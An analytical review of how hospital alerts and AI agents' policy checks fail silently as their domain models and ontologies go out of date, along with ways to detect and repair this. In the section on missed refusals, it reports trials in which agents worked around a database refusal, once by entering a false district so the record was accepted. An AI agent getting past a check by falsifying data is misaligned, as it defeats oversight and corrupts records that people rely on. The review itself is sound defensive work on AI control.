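There is much less evidence on harm. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found that reports described the possible effect on patient care for only 29 (22%) of the malfunctions in the literature. The Brigham figures count alerts, and a missing alert does no harm if the doctor orders the test anyway. Nobody has worked out how many patients went without a thyroid or lead test because the alerts failed.

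### How hospitals notice, and what they miss

Hospitals have four main ways of finding a faulty alert, and each is suited to different faults:

| Way of noticing | Alert suddenly stops | Alert slowly declines | Needless alerts begin | Rule faulty from its first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from users | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | Only if it produces needless alerts |
| Comments from doctors who dismiss an alert | No | No | Often | Only if it produces needless alerts |
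| Tracking how often each alert appears | Yes, unless it was rare | With difficulty | Yes, if there are enough of them | No |
| Test patients | Yes, if staff repeat the test | Only if the test records use current codes | Only if some test patients should not trigger the alert | Yes, if the tester knows the right answer |

Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 study, but they mostly report alerts that shouldn't have appeared. At the Brigham, they reported the two faults that caused extra alerts almost immediately, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years. Of the 68 malfunctions, 33 caused alerts to appear when they shouldn't and 18 stopped them from appearing when they should. Since so many of the cases came from user reports, the true share of malfunctions that suppress alerts is probably higher.

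Complaints don't always reach the right people either. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about a malfunction while software developers and the staff responsible for patient safety did not.

#### Doctors' comments

Doctors who dismiss an alert can often type a reason. Hospitals keep these comments for audits, but usually nobody acts on them. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) read a sample from the Brigham's parent organisation, which by then used Epic's software. For the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, they checked the comments against patients' records and the rules' logic. They judged 62 of the rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement.

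One broken rule was meant to recommend a beta-blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It missed patients' existing prescriptions for carvedilol, a beta-blocker, because the drug classification listed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule left out. One doctor commented, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Another rule, for low potassium, also triggered an alert when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning that the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. After a correction, that alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474.

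The 62 broken rules are 22% of the 282 that produced at least one alert during the study, whereas Kassakian and colleagues confirmed faults in only 2% of theirs. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic. The other likely reason is that comments can reveal a rule that has always been wrong. Such faults are common, and 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 study had been there since the rule went live.

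Sorting the comments is fairly easy. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how many of their comments showed irritation, which they detected with a simple list of words and punctuation. Of the top 20 rules, 16 were broken or needed improvement, compared with about 12 in a random selection. Using a trained classifier gave 17, while ranking the rules by how often they attracted any comment gave only 8.

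But people can comment on an alert only if it appears. A rule that had been silent throughout the study was therefore not among the 282, and doctors whose new amiodarone patients triggered no alert had nowhere to report that it was missing.

In a more recent Mayo Clinic study, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user by counting how often staff dismissed them in the first half of 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the dismissals. One of these warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and its dismissals rose sharply in April. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it. The rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so hospital practice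 had apparently changed while the rule stayed the same. The clinic's staff also pointed to high turnover among nurses and to the alert being aimed at the wrong people, so it isn't clear how much the masking policy contributed. Because the screening counted only dismissals, it too could not have found an alert that had stopped appearing.

#### Counting alerts

Tracking how often each alert appears is the obvious way to find silent failures. It uncovered 17 of the 68 malfunctions, and it would have exposed the lead fault within days if anyone had been checking the counts.

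Kassakian and colleagues tested an automatic version, the control chart, which factories use to monitor production. It flags, for example, a count more than three standard deviations from the average, or eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. The method needs a reasonably stable history, so it worked for only 154 of the 226 alerts. Among those, it flagged 18 of the 19 odd patterns the expert had picked out by eye, and 44 alerts that had looked normal to the expert.

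That makes 62 flags, including three of the four confirmed malfunctions. The fourth was the flu alert, whose seasonal pattern presumably ruled out a control chart. An analyst would have had to check about 20 flags for each confirmed malfunction. However, some of the unexplained patterns may also have been faults, and nobody investigated the 44.

A rule that was faulty from its first day has no normal period to compare with, so its alert count can look steady. A slow decline is also hard to detect. If the amiodarone alerts fell by 4% or 5% a month, comparing each month with the last would hardly have distinguished the fault from ordinary variation. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six statistical methods on four alerts with known faults. Five of the methods detected the faults in the lead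 alert and in one about pneumococcal vaccination. They credit only the sixth, E-Divisive with Median, with detecting the fault in the amiodarone alert. A slow decline is therefore detectable in principle, but a test on four alerts already known to be faulty can't establish how many false alarms a method would raise among hundreds of working ones.

Rare alerts are harder still. If an alert appears at random $\lambda$ times a year on average, the chance that it stays silent for $t$ years while working properly is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This drops below 1% only when

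$$t > \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}$$

The lead alert appeared about 208 times a day, so one weekday without one would have been enough to raise suspicion, but an alert that normally appears twice a year would have to be absent for more than two years.

#### Test patients and the codes themselves

A test patient is an invented record for which the tester knows which alerts should appear. Testing with these records doesn't depend on complaints or on a normal period for comparison, and it revealed the amiodarone fault, though by accident. Testing found only 5 of the 68 malfunctions, but that figure understates its value because the study mostly left out faults that hospitals had found and fixed before a rule went live.

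But the test record has to resemble real patients' records. If the Brigham had relied on a test patient created in 2008, that record would presumably have kept code 40, and the alert would have passed every test until 2013. In the enoxaparin case, a tester who ordered the dummy entry directly would have seen the alert appear. Staff also tend to test the rule they have just edited, so they would not have noticed an accidental change to the lead rule. Some organisations don't allow tests in the live system, which makes it hard to confirm that a rule still works there.

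Two of the 68 malfunctions were found by a less common method, watching the codes that a rule depends on. An analyst found the Equetro fault after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for Tegretol-XR, an older brand that the rule did include, because doctors had switched to Equetro. The same method would probably have caught the amiodarone fault within weeks. The alerts took a year to start falling, but new prescriptions under code 40 must have stopped almost as soon as the code changed.

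## Whether the evidence carries over to AI agents

Hospital alerts advise doctors, while action checks control software, so the hospital evidence may not apply to agents. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how an agent's action check performs as its domain model ages. The case for concern is therefore an argument in steps:

1. Agents' action checks depend on domain models.
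2. Those models fall behind the world they describe.
3. The mismatch often causes missed refusals.
4. Nobody notices soon.
5. So the checks weaken without warning.

### How many checks depend on a domain model

Many agent checks use almost no domain model. According to Xiong and colleagues, existing defences mostly work on prompts, particular tools, flows of data or planned sequences of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives examples such as a rule that an agent may act only during permitted hours and a rule that its record must name an owner and a purpose. The rule about hours can't become out of date as a result of Delmar's purchase of Harrow.

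A rule that only limits when an agent can make payments can't stop it from paying a sanctioned party during permitted hours. A rule about who may receive money has to refer to categories, and someone has to maintain them. *POLAR* (2026), which judges whether an agent's action could be undone, relies on a person to write out by hand how each tool affects the records in a given domain.

Even a rule about a single tool assumes something about what the tool does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested software that lets agents create code repositories on GitHub. If the agent leaves out the "private" setting, version 1.4.0 requests a private repository and version 1.3.0 requests a public one. A check that forbids public repositories and treats a missing setting as private would work with version 1.4.0. If a company went back to 1.3.0, the same call would pass the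 check and the code would become public.

The first premise therefore holds for rules about things outside the agent's own software, and partly for rules about tools. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the checks in use are rules of either kind.

### Whether agents' models fall behind

Software that controls agents can reread many facts. *POLAR* rebuilds its record of the current situation at every turn, using the database and the calls the agent has already made. In the strict form of He and Yu's design (*When AI Agents Commit*, 2026), an action takes effect only if every input the agent reasoned from, including the policy, is unchanged. Their prototype prevented every fault they injected and added about 3 milliseconds to each transaction.

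General statements may also stay true longer than specific facts. Xiong and colleagues developed their ontology on training tasks from one benchmark, then used it unchanged on two others. No attack succeeded on any of the three benchmarks.

But He and Yu's software can react to a new policy only after someone has entered it. Xiong and colleagues' benchmarks differ in their tasks and tools, and the attacks were instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The benchmarks don't test what happens when a government changes its sanctions. Agents use the same sanctions lists and terminologies as everyone else, and these have the delays described earlier, so the second premise carries over almost unchanged.

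### Which kind of error to expect

A careful designer can make most gaps in a model cause false refusals. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a system that blocks any tool call containing an identifier missing from the ontology and gives the agent a list of valid ones. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes one that sends any action matching no rule to a person.

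The system's developers tested it on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people had judged the cases independently, and the system agreed with them on 120. They would have allowed the other 30, which the system sent for review, so it let through nothing they would have stopped. Open Policy Agent and Cedar, the rule engines described earlier, scored the same.

That is decent evidence that strict rules err towards refusing, but the rules were new and had no time to go out of date. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also ran 60,000 synthetic cases, some of which involved policy changes. When they switched off the part that ties each decision to the policy version in force at the time, wrongly allowed actions rose from none to 6.65% of all cases. That figure depends on how many policy-change cases they wrote, so it can't serve as an estimate for real systems. The result does show that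 a system built to fail safely can still allow actions it should refuse if it stops tracking policy versions.

Rejecting unknown identifiers doesn't help when the status of a known one changes, as Harrow's does when Delmar buys it. In the hospital collection of 68 malfunctions, more produced needless alerts than suppressed necessary ones, although users are much more likely to report needless alerts than missing ones. "Often" is therefore too strong for agents in general, but more plausible for prohibitions that depend on a growing list, such as sanctions rules.

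### After a missed refusal

If an alert fails to appear, the doctor may still order the thyroid test. An AI agent's action is usually checked right before it runs, and what follows the check is automatic. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the software releases the action to the tool once the rules produce "allow" and no "deny".

Even if the check would miss a prohibited payment, the agent might not propose it. If $a$ is the chance that the agent proposes the payment and $m$ is the chance that the check then misses it, the payment goes through with probability $a \times m$. An agent that treats the check's permission as sufficient has a higher $a$, because it doesn't look for other reasons to hold back.

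There is only a little evidence on how agents behave here, and it is mixed. Brown (2026), in *Quipu*, asked agents based on four Claude models to enter five records in a database that explained its refusals. One record belonged to a district where the agent had no authority, so no honest edit could make it acceptable. Each model had three trials:

| What the agent did after the refusal | Trials |
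|---|---|
| Tried to store the record in another part of the database, where a rule stopped it | 5 |
| Declined every workaround as a falsification | 3 |
| Dropped the record | 2 |
| Sent it through someone with the right authority | 1 |
| Assigned the household to the wrong district, which the database accepted | 1 |

The false record got in because no rule stated which district a household belonged to. Twelve trials of one task can't establish how common this is, but they suggest a danger that is probably smaller in hospitals. An agent that can retry within seconds may find a gap in the model, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. When the model wrongly refuses a valid record, the agent's retries can then lead to a false record being accepted.

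A better language model may not help much. Brown cites a study by Gaston Besanson in which agents given defective evidence took costly actions based on it at about the same rate across four models, although the most expensive model cost about 15 times as much as the cheapest.

### More actions and better records

Agents can act far more often than people, so a fault that lasts a month can do more damage. But more actions also make some faults easier to detect. If a rule normally refuses $\lambda$ payments a year, the earlier formula implies that chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the rule has refused none for about $4.6/\lambda$ years, or about eight days if $\lambda$ is 200.

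The expected number of prohibited payments that go through in that time is

$$\lambda \times \frac{4.6}{\lambda} = 4.6$$

whatever the volume. So if someone is watching the count, a busier agent needn't do more damage before the company finds the fault. If nobody is, a hundred times as many payments means a hundred times as many missed refusals. The calculation applies only to a rule that stops refusing altogether. If the model lacks one newly sanctioned company, the rule keeps refusing all the others and the count looks normal.

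Agents' actions can also leave much better records than doctors' decisions do. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), the log links each decision to the rule and evidence behind it. Brown replayed 56 logged decisions from a synthetic run in which one rule changed partway through. All 50 approvals were correct under the old rule but would have looked like errors under the new one. Brown couldn't fully rerun the other six decisions, all refusals, because the database had discarded the entries it refused.

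Many logs contain less than this. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if the definition of an action can change, a record that only names the action doesn't show what the action meant at the time. *ContextNest* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a superseded risk policy, with no record of which version of the policy the agent used.

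A good log doesn't show that the model is out of date either. A payment to a company sanctioned yesterday looks like any other approved payment until someone gets newer data and reruns the check.

Tests have the same weakness if developers derive them from the domain model. Tuan and Sanyal generate test scenarios from an ontology and acknowledge that these systematically miss any regulation the ontology omits. With 30% of the ontology's regulatory constraints deliberately withheld, their scenarios covered 48% of 125 requirements taken from primary legal sources. They also propose a certificate that becomes invalid if the agent's code, language model or ontology changes. If the law changes and nobody updates the ontology, the certificate stays valid until it expires.

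Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how a company uses its records. A company that reruns last month's actions against this month's data could find a missed refusal within weeks, while the amiodarone fault lasted more than three years.

### When the language model knows more than the ontology

The Brigham's alert rules could use only the codes and conditions that staff had given them, but an agent's language model may have read that Delmar bought Harrow and could then hold back a payment that the check would allow. Language models can judge some cases well. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' test on EU and Austrian law, Gemma 4 31B received the facts and summaries of the official sources, and agreed with the two people on 146 of the 150 cases.

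This safeguard is limited because a language model's training data end at some date and seldom include private facts, such as who owns a small supplier. The model's knowledge can help an agent decline a payment, but the agent still can't force through one that the check wrongly refuses. If developers also put the ontology in the prompt, the model may follow the ontology instead of what it learned in training.

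The 1,800-run experiment by Tuan and Sanyal gives some evidence on that last point. They wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five fields: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B) answered every task three times under each of four conditions:

- with no domain material
- with eight paragraphs of prose taken from the ontology's source documents
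- with the ontology in structured form
- with the structured ontology and an AI judge that scored each answer but didn't alter it

Separately, Claude Sonnet 4 scored all the answers for the experiment on a scale from 0 to 1.

Supplying the structured ontology raised Claude's average from 0.58 with no material to 0.77. The gain was 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, but averaged only 0.12 in the other three fields, presumably because Claude already knew more about them. The prose version did at least as well, with an average of 0.83.

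On some tasks, though, the structured ontology lowered the score. The table shows three of these and, in the first row, the task with the largest gain:

| Task (Claude's average over three runs) | No material | Prose | Structured ontology | Structured ontology and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a "buy now, pay later" case | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Levels of PCI-DSS, a security standard for card payments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
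| Combined ratio, an insurer's claims and expenses relative to its premiums | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persistency and lapse, which describe whether customers keep their policies | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the ontology took up room in the prompt that Claude could otherwise have used to recall its own knowledge. They cite other research in which language models relied too heavily on supplied material. If they are right, an out-of-date ontology could both misdirect the check and make the agent less likely to use newer knowledge.

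The table only partly supports this. The prose came from the same source documents and didn't lower any of these scores, so the cause may be the structured version's format or its length (about 3,000 tokens, against 2,000 for the prose) rather than its content. Chance may also explain much of the fall on PCI-DSS, where the scores in the last two columns are 0.42 and 0.89 even though both come from the same kind of prompt and the judge changed nothing. The other two falls appear in both columns.

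The scoring has problems too. Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own answers as well as the other models', and Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which AI judges agreed with experts on only 64–68% of specialised tasks. The correct answers came from the same ontology that the language models received. If a definition in it had been out of date, an answer that repeated it would have scored higher than one that gave the newer fact. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

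The experiment is limited as evidence about action checks mainly because it tested information in a prompt, not enforcement, and because the ontology didn't become outdated during the study.

### Whether other controls make up for a weak check

Even if the first four premises hold for a particular check, the company may have other checks. The payments company's bank probably screens payments too. If each check independently misses 5% of prohibited payments, only 0.25% get past both. But if both use the same out-of-date list, they miss the same payments, and the figure stays at 5%. A second check therefore helps much more if its data come from a different source. If the bank stops a payment that the company's check allowed, that is also a reason to review the company's model.

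### How to measure the effect of age

Some 2026 studies come close to a direct test. Kim and Kang approved two requests to create a repository under version 1.4.0 of a tool and carried them out under version 1.3.0, three times each. One request asked for a private repository, and the other didn't specify visibility. Allowing every request produced three public repositories, while blocking every request also stopped the three harmless ones. Their own method, which examined what each request would do under the other version, made neither error. Counting both kinds of error is the right measure, but the experiment changed the tool rather than a domain model and used only two different requests.

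*PolicyBank* (2026) uses tasks in which an agent's written policy differs from what the benchmark's answers require. An out-of-date policy would create the same kind of gap, but these policies were flawed from the start. There is also no standard benchmark. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, lists which shared benchmarks to use for ontology quality among its open questions.

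Researchers could run a direct test with data that already exist. Sanctions would be a good subject, because governments publish dated changes:

1. Collect payments that agents proposed over two years, including the full details of those the check refused.
2. Ask people who can't see the model to decide from dated legal sources and ownership records whether the check should have refused each payment on its date.
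3. Run every payment through the check with each earlier release of the model, keeping the rules and the other software the same.
4. Group the results by the age of the release on the date of the payment.

For releases of age $g$, the two error rates are

$$M(g) = \frac{\text{prohibited payments allowed}}{\text{all prohibited payments}}, \qquad F(g) = \frac{\text{permitted payments refused}}{\text{all permitted payments}}$$

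A new release will have some errors too, so the effect of age on missed refusals is $M(g) - M(0)$. $M$ divides wrongly allowed actions by all prohibited actions, whereas Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide them by all cases. If one payment in 2,500 is prohibited, a check that never refused anything would have an error rate of only 0.04% by their measure, but $M$ would be 100%.

The main practical difficulty is that prohibited payments are rare. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 460 prohibited payments for each age of release. Real logs are unlikely to contain that many, so researchers would have to add invented ones, such as a payment to each newly sanctioned company just before and just after its listing. They could then see how the check handles each kind of change, and a company could weight the results by how often each kind occurs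 in its own business.

Researchers could also use the same payments to test for versioning failures. They would run an old set of rules with newer releases of the model to see whether any rule depends on a code that the publisher has since retired.

Replaying fixed payments can't show how an agent would react to a refusal, or whether it would hold back a payment because it had information missing from the model. A smaller experiment could run live agents in a simulated company with old releases. Only half of the agents would have the ontology in their prompts, and the researchers would count the prohibited payments each group completed.

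## Ways of keeping a model current

Companies have to maintain their models without waiting for such experiments. Most of the methods come from medicine and from research on ontologies, and there is little evidence on how many wrong decisions any of them prevents. The methods address different faults, so a company that adopts only one may leave most faults uncorrected.

### Codes that keep their meaning

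Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) sets out twelve requirements for medical terminologies. One is permanence, which means editors may rename or retire a concept but never delete it or change its meaning. They can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they add another kind, as long as the old concept meant the implantable kind all along. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because a patient who got the first diagnosis in 1980 didn't necessarily have hepatitis C.

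Cimino also advises against codes that show a concept's place in the hierarchy. If 1280 belongs under 1200 and 1200 under 1000, software can find everything under 1000 by looking for codes that begin with 1. But editors then can't move a concept without giving it a new code or breaking the scheme.

These requirements would prevent some versioning failures. The amiodarone alert failed because the drug's code changed, and Cimino advises against both changing and reusing codes. Lee and colleagues call the requirements foundational for clinical terminologies, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* explains how SNOMED CT meets each one. This is evidence that the requirements are widely accepted, but not that following them reduces faults. SNOMED CT's editors still widened the meaning of "infectious mononucleosis" while keeping its old code.

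Catch-all classes can change meaning even if nobody edits them. Suppose a company requires a second approval for payments to any "supplier not elsewhere classified". If an editor then adds the class "cloud provider", cloud providers leave the catch-all class and no longer need the second approval. Cimino recommends having no such classes because their definitions depend on what else the terminology contains.

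Keeping every concept permanently causes little trouble at first, but the retired concepts accumulate, and SNOMED CT now has almost 144,000 of them. Old and new ways of recording the same thing also build up. A hospital might record "pneumonia" with the modifier "left lower lobe" for years, until the terminology adds a single concept that combines them. Software can recognise that the old and new records are equivalent only if the new concept has a formal definition that names its parts.

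### Stored cases and ripple-down rules

XCON's rules were difficult to change without damaging others, and permanent codes don't help with this problem. Compton and Jansen proposed a method for it in 1988, after maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory. Its maintainers kept a database of cases the system had once got wrong, called "cornerstone cases", and tested later changes against them.

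Compton and Jansen came to think that experts explaining a conclusion make up a justification that fits the case in front of them, rather than report how they reached it. A rule that sounds general may therefore hold only in that context. For this reason, experts using Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, never edit an old rule. They add an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the exception applies only to cases that reach that rule.

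Suppose the payments company starts with one rule that allows payments to any approved supplier. Its cornerstone case is a correct payment to Tane, whose majority owner is an investment firm. In April the rule allows a payment to Harrow, which now belongs to Delmar, and a compliance officer notices the mistake. The officer has to give a condition that is true of the Harrow case and false of every case where the rule gave the correct result.

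The officer first suggests "the majority owner is an investment firm". This is true of Harrow, but it is also true of Tane, so the exception would stop legitimate payments and the software rejects it. The officer then suggests "the majority owner is under sanctions", which is true only of Harrow. The software accepts this exception and stores the Harrow case with it:

```
IF the payee is an approved supplier THEN pay
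    EXCEPT IF the majority owner is under sanctions THEN refuse
```

If a government later licenses certain payments to Harrow, the officer can add an exception to the exception. The officer needs to understand only how a few cases differ, not the whole rule base.

The method assumes that the old cases still have the right answers. Suppose the company also stored a correct payment to Orrin, in which Delmar owned a 30% stake. The regulator then lowers the ownership threshold from half to a quarter, and the officer tries to add the exception "a sanctioned party owns at least a quarter". The software rejects the exception because it would change the result for Orrin, even though that result is now wrong. Each stored case therefore needs a date, and somebody has to review the affected cases whenever the law changes.

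Exceptions can also leave gaps. If a separate rule allows payments to group companies, the sanctions exception under "approved supplier" doesn't apply to them, and the officer has to add it again under that rule. The officer also adds an exception only after someone notices a wrong decision, which is less likely when the system fails to refuse a payment. Companies have sold products based on ripple-down rules, so the method is practical, but this doesn't show how quickly it corrects a rule after the world changes.

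A company can use stored cases without adopting the rest of the method. If it reruns them with every new release, it can detect a rule that has stopped working because its class has become empty, since a case the rule should refuse will be accepted.

### Comparing what two releases entail

A stored case can reveal a problem only if it happens to involve the part of the model that changed. Comparing the releases themselves covers more, but the result depends on what the software compares. A textual comparison lists the lines that differ between two files. A comparison of entailments lists the conclusions that differ:

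$$\text{gained} = \text{Cn}(O_2) \setminus \text{Cn}(O_1), \qquad \text{lost} = \text{Cn}(O_1) \setminus \text{Cn}(O_2)$$

where $\text{Cn}(O)$ is again everything that the ontology $O$ entails. That set is infinite, so in practice the software compares the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether each known company is a sanctioned party.

Suppose an editor lowers the ownership threshold in the payments ontology from 50% to 25%. The textual comparison shows one changed number. Delmar is under sanctions, and the model contains these ownership records:

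| Company | Owner | Share | Follows that it is sanctioned at 50%? | At 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A port operator | Delmar | 30% | No | Yes |
| A trucking firm | The port operator | 60% | No | Yes |
| A warehouse | The trucking firm | 45% | No | Yes |

The edit adds three conclusions here, and in a model with thousands of ownership records it could add hundreds. Conversely, reordering a file or rewriting its comments may change thousands of lines without changing any conclusions.

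Biologists use the Cell Ontology to label types of cell. It used to class endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a kind of epithelial cell. Most biologists treat the two as separate, so the editors adopted that view, and the reasoner then reclassified more than 40 cell types, according to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*. The ontology's editors and outside experts now see a readable summary of each proposed edit, including its effects on the classification, before they approve it. Better tools have also let the team publish about once a month instead of once or twice a year.

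SNOMED CT separates the relationships its authors state from those that software infers, which makes this kind of comparison easier. SNOMED International runs more than 200 automated checks on each release. Lee and colleagues note that these checks mainly test whether the release meets technical requirements, so a release can pass them and still remove a concept from a hospital's value set.

Users therefore need to compare releases themselves. For each rule, the payments company could compute the value set under both releases and list the members gained and lost. Reviewers would check lost members first if membership leads to a refusal, and gained members first if it grants an exemption. The company could also rerun last month's payments under both releases and list the verdicts that differ, to see how much each change matters in practice.

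The method mainly requires people's time, since somebody who knows the rules has to read the lists. It can't find a change that the publisher missed. If both releases list the founding family as Harrow's owner, the comparison shows no difference.

### Predicting which classes will change

Maintainers can't recheck everything, so it would help to know which parts of a model are likely to change next. Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach (2015), in *Release Early, Release Often*, tried to predict this from past versions of 139 vocabularies. Most came from a public collection of web vocabularies, and the others included occupations in the Dutch historical censuses and the ontology of DBpedia, a database version of Wikipedia.

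To predict which classes would change, researchers trained standard machine learning methods on counts of things such as each class's subclasses, siblings (classes with the same parent) and members. They labelled a class as changed if its name, properties or members differed in a later version. The most useful features were mostly member counts for the censuses and mostly subclass and sibling counts for DBpedia.

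In one of its successes, the method predicted that DBpedia's class "college coach" would change. The number of articles in the class rose from 2,787 to 3,520, 4,036 and then 4,870 over successive versions. The class then got a new parent, and its number of siblings rose from 23 to 344.

The paper reports F-measures of 0.84, 0.93 and 0.79 for its main groups of vocabularies. An F-measure is a score out of 1 that combines the share of a method's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The detailed results vary much more. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that the method ranks a changed class above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

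| Vocabulary | What the test used | F-measure | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingvoj (languages) | Held-out parts of the training data | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| FAO (food and agriculture) | Held-out parts of the training data | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| GeoNames (places) | Held-out parts of the training data | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 134 web vocabularies, on average | Held-out parts of the training data | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| DBpedia | Held-out parts of the training data | 0.98 | 0.81 |
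| DBpedia | The next version | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The last row is the closest to what a maintainer needs, and its result is only slightly better than chance. The web vocabularies have a high F-measure but a ROC area near 0.5. This can happen if nearly all the classes have the same outcome, because always guessing that outcome then gives a high F-measure.

Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues also found that changes were easier to predict in vocabularies with more past versions, and that most of their methods did better when releases were close together. They conclude that publishers should release early and often. This would give prediction methods more versions to learn from, but a vocabulary whose changes are easy to predict may still be out of date.

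The deeper problem is that the method predicts edits to the model rather than changes in the world. If nobody has updated the ownership records for years, a predictor trained on the model's history will give ownership a low probability of change, and reviewers who follow it will look elsewhere. Used alone, the method would direct attention to the parts that people already maintain. But it takes few resources to run, and could reasonably be used to set the order of a review that eventually covers the whole model.

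### What a panel recommended for hospital alerts

Hospitals need routines as well as tools for maintaining alerts. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives its views in several rounds until it reaches some agreement. The study started from the causes of malfunctions that Wright and colleagues had identified earlier, including updates to code sets.

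The researchers collected 72 practices from the literature, interviews and their own earlier work. In the first round, 28 experts helped reduce these to 47, and in the second, 25 experts rated how important and how feasible each one was. The practices fall into seven categories. Five cover the stages of an alert, from specification to monitoring in live use, and the other two cover the people in charge and the management of the underlying knowledge. Tracking how often each alert appears falls under monitoring.

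This is evidence of what experienced people consider useful, but the study didn't compare hospitals that followed the practices with hospitals that didn't, so it can't show how many malfunctions the practices prevent. The panel regarded the 47 practices as an ideal that not every organisation has the money or staff to meet, and the most robust processes require a data warehouse (a central store that collects data from an organisation's other systems). Experts also asked how hospitals and software suppliers should share the responsibility.

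In action checks, three different organisations may publish the terminology, supply the checking software and write the rules, so a code change can cause a fault even if each does its own part properly. A register that lists the codes each rule uses and names a person responsible for each rule would make it easy to tell the right people when a code changes.

### Updates drafted by language models

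Much of the delay in revising a model comes from writing the revision. Language models can now do a lot of that work, and several ontology teams use them routinely. The best-described case is the Experimental Factor Ontology, which researchers use to label diseases, traits and drug responses in genetic studies. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* (McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that handles requests for changes to the ontology. One plans the work, one searches the literature, one looks for existing terms in other ontologies, and one writes the edit.

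By May 2026, the ontology's releases included 97 terms that the agents had written and human curators had reviewed. Eight of the agents' proposals covered subtypes of bronchiectasis, a lung disease for which the ontology had only one general class.

The team also asked three expert curators and the agents for the same 104 imported terms and five new disease classes. The agents took 42 to 61 minutes and the curators 78 to 175. The curators' time included quality control that a person would still have to do on the agents' work, so the comparison somewhat overstates the agents' speed advantage. The agents wrote the most complete definitions and made fewer typing errors, but the curators added more links to other databases.

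One of the five requests was for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for haemochromatosis, which the ontology already contained. The right response was to add the name as a synonym. Only one of the three curators did so, while the other two and the agents created a new class. A rule about haemochromatosis could then miss patients recorded under the duplicate class.

Other studies report high accuracy on narrower tasks. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model reached an F-measure of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for the human benchmark. The human annotators reviewed 16 cases where the model's answer differed from the reference answer and judged the model correct every time. Reading the model's reasoning cut the review to about a minute per case, but may also have persuaded them to agree with it. The study suggests accepting high-confidence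 answers automatically and sending only the ambiguous ones to experts.

Cell Ontology editors had accepted 434 of 607 longer descriptions written by a language model, or 71%. The other 29% were awaiting further review, so that figure isn't an error rate. All model-written content goes through the same expert review as content written by people. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* cites research by Toro and others in which users who knew less about a field were more likely to accept a wrong definition, which is a good reason to choose reviewers carefully.

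Review can also become thin as the volume grows. *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (2026) describes using a language model to check the Wikipedia links in an ontology of software languages. Software tested some of the results automatically, for example by checking that the proposed articles existed. A person reviewed all the proposed replacements. For the proposals to fill in missing links, the reviewer looked at the first ten and then approved the whole batch, leaving closer checks to a separate step. The project ran 1,117 generated queries and updates in total. Even if all ten were right, that is weak evidence about the others, since with an error rate of 26% a random sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in 20:

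$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

Approving a batch of edits after checking a small sample would be much riskier for an action check than for Wikipedia links, because a single wrong edit can change many verdicts, whereas a wrong link does little harm.

McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's errors may look plausible even to experts. For instance, a model might confuse "kidney neoplasm", a valid class, with "kidney cancer", which has a different meaning. They ask the agents to cite the sentence in the literature that supports each part of a definition, but curators can't check every citation by hand, and the agents can invent content there too. The team also marks every term an agent has added or changed so that a better language model can recheck it later.

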